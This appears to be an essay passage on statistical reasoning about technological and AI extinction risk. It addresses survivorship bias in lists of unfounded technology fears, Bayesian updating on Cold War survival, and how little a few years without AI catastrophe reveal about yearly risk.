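In a public debate in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun listed earlier technologies that people had feared, including writing, the printing press and trains. People who make this argument usually conclude that fears about AI are exaggerated too.

This list of mistaken fears has ordinary survivorship bias because it includes only feared technologies that turned out to be safe enough to keep. It leaves out airships, which carried passengers until a series of fatal fires and crashes, and some pesticides that proved as harmful as their critics had said. Anyone could name ten groundless fears whether 20% or 95% of feared technologies turned out well, so the list isn't evidence for one rate over the other. A pessimist who listed only asbestos, airships and pesticides would have an equally bad argument.

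A better version of the argument starts from the fact that no technology, feared or not, has ended humanity. Thomas's reasoning implies that this is evidence, even though we could not have observed the opposite. But the resulting estimate depends heavily on how one counts inventions, as Freitas-Groff's figures showed, and inventions that could never have ended humanity shouldn't count.

Many technologies became safe only after they had killed people. Engineers learned to build better boilers and engines because earlier ones exploded or caught fire. This record is a good reason to expect progress on AI accidents that people survive and can investigate, but it is much weaker evidence about a first accident so large that nobody can learn from it.

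### "Survival tells us nothing"

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* quotes and disputes a popular form of the opposite argument, that surviving the Cold War is not evidence of anything, because only people in worlds that survived can discuss it.

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between a dangerous world, where the Cold War had a 99% chance of ending humanity, and a safe one, where it had a 10% chance. Survival has a probability of 1% in the dangerous world and 90% in the safe one, so her probability for the dangerous world falls to 1.1%. To keep it at 50%, she would have to adopt the restricted reference class described above. Many possible nuclear wars would have left survivors, and for those wars the argument fails even if its premises are accepted.

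For AI, though, the claim is close to the truth for a much simpler reason: the record is short. Suppose a world with no risk and a world with a 10% yearly risk of extinction start out equally likely. Four years without a catastrophe lower the probability of the risky world from 50% to 40%. If its yearly risk is 1%, the probability falls only to 49%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, four such years rule out only yearly risks above about 53% at 95% confidence, and even that assumes the models of 2022 were already capable of causing a catastrophe.
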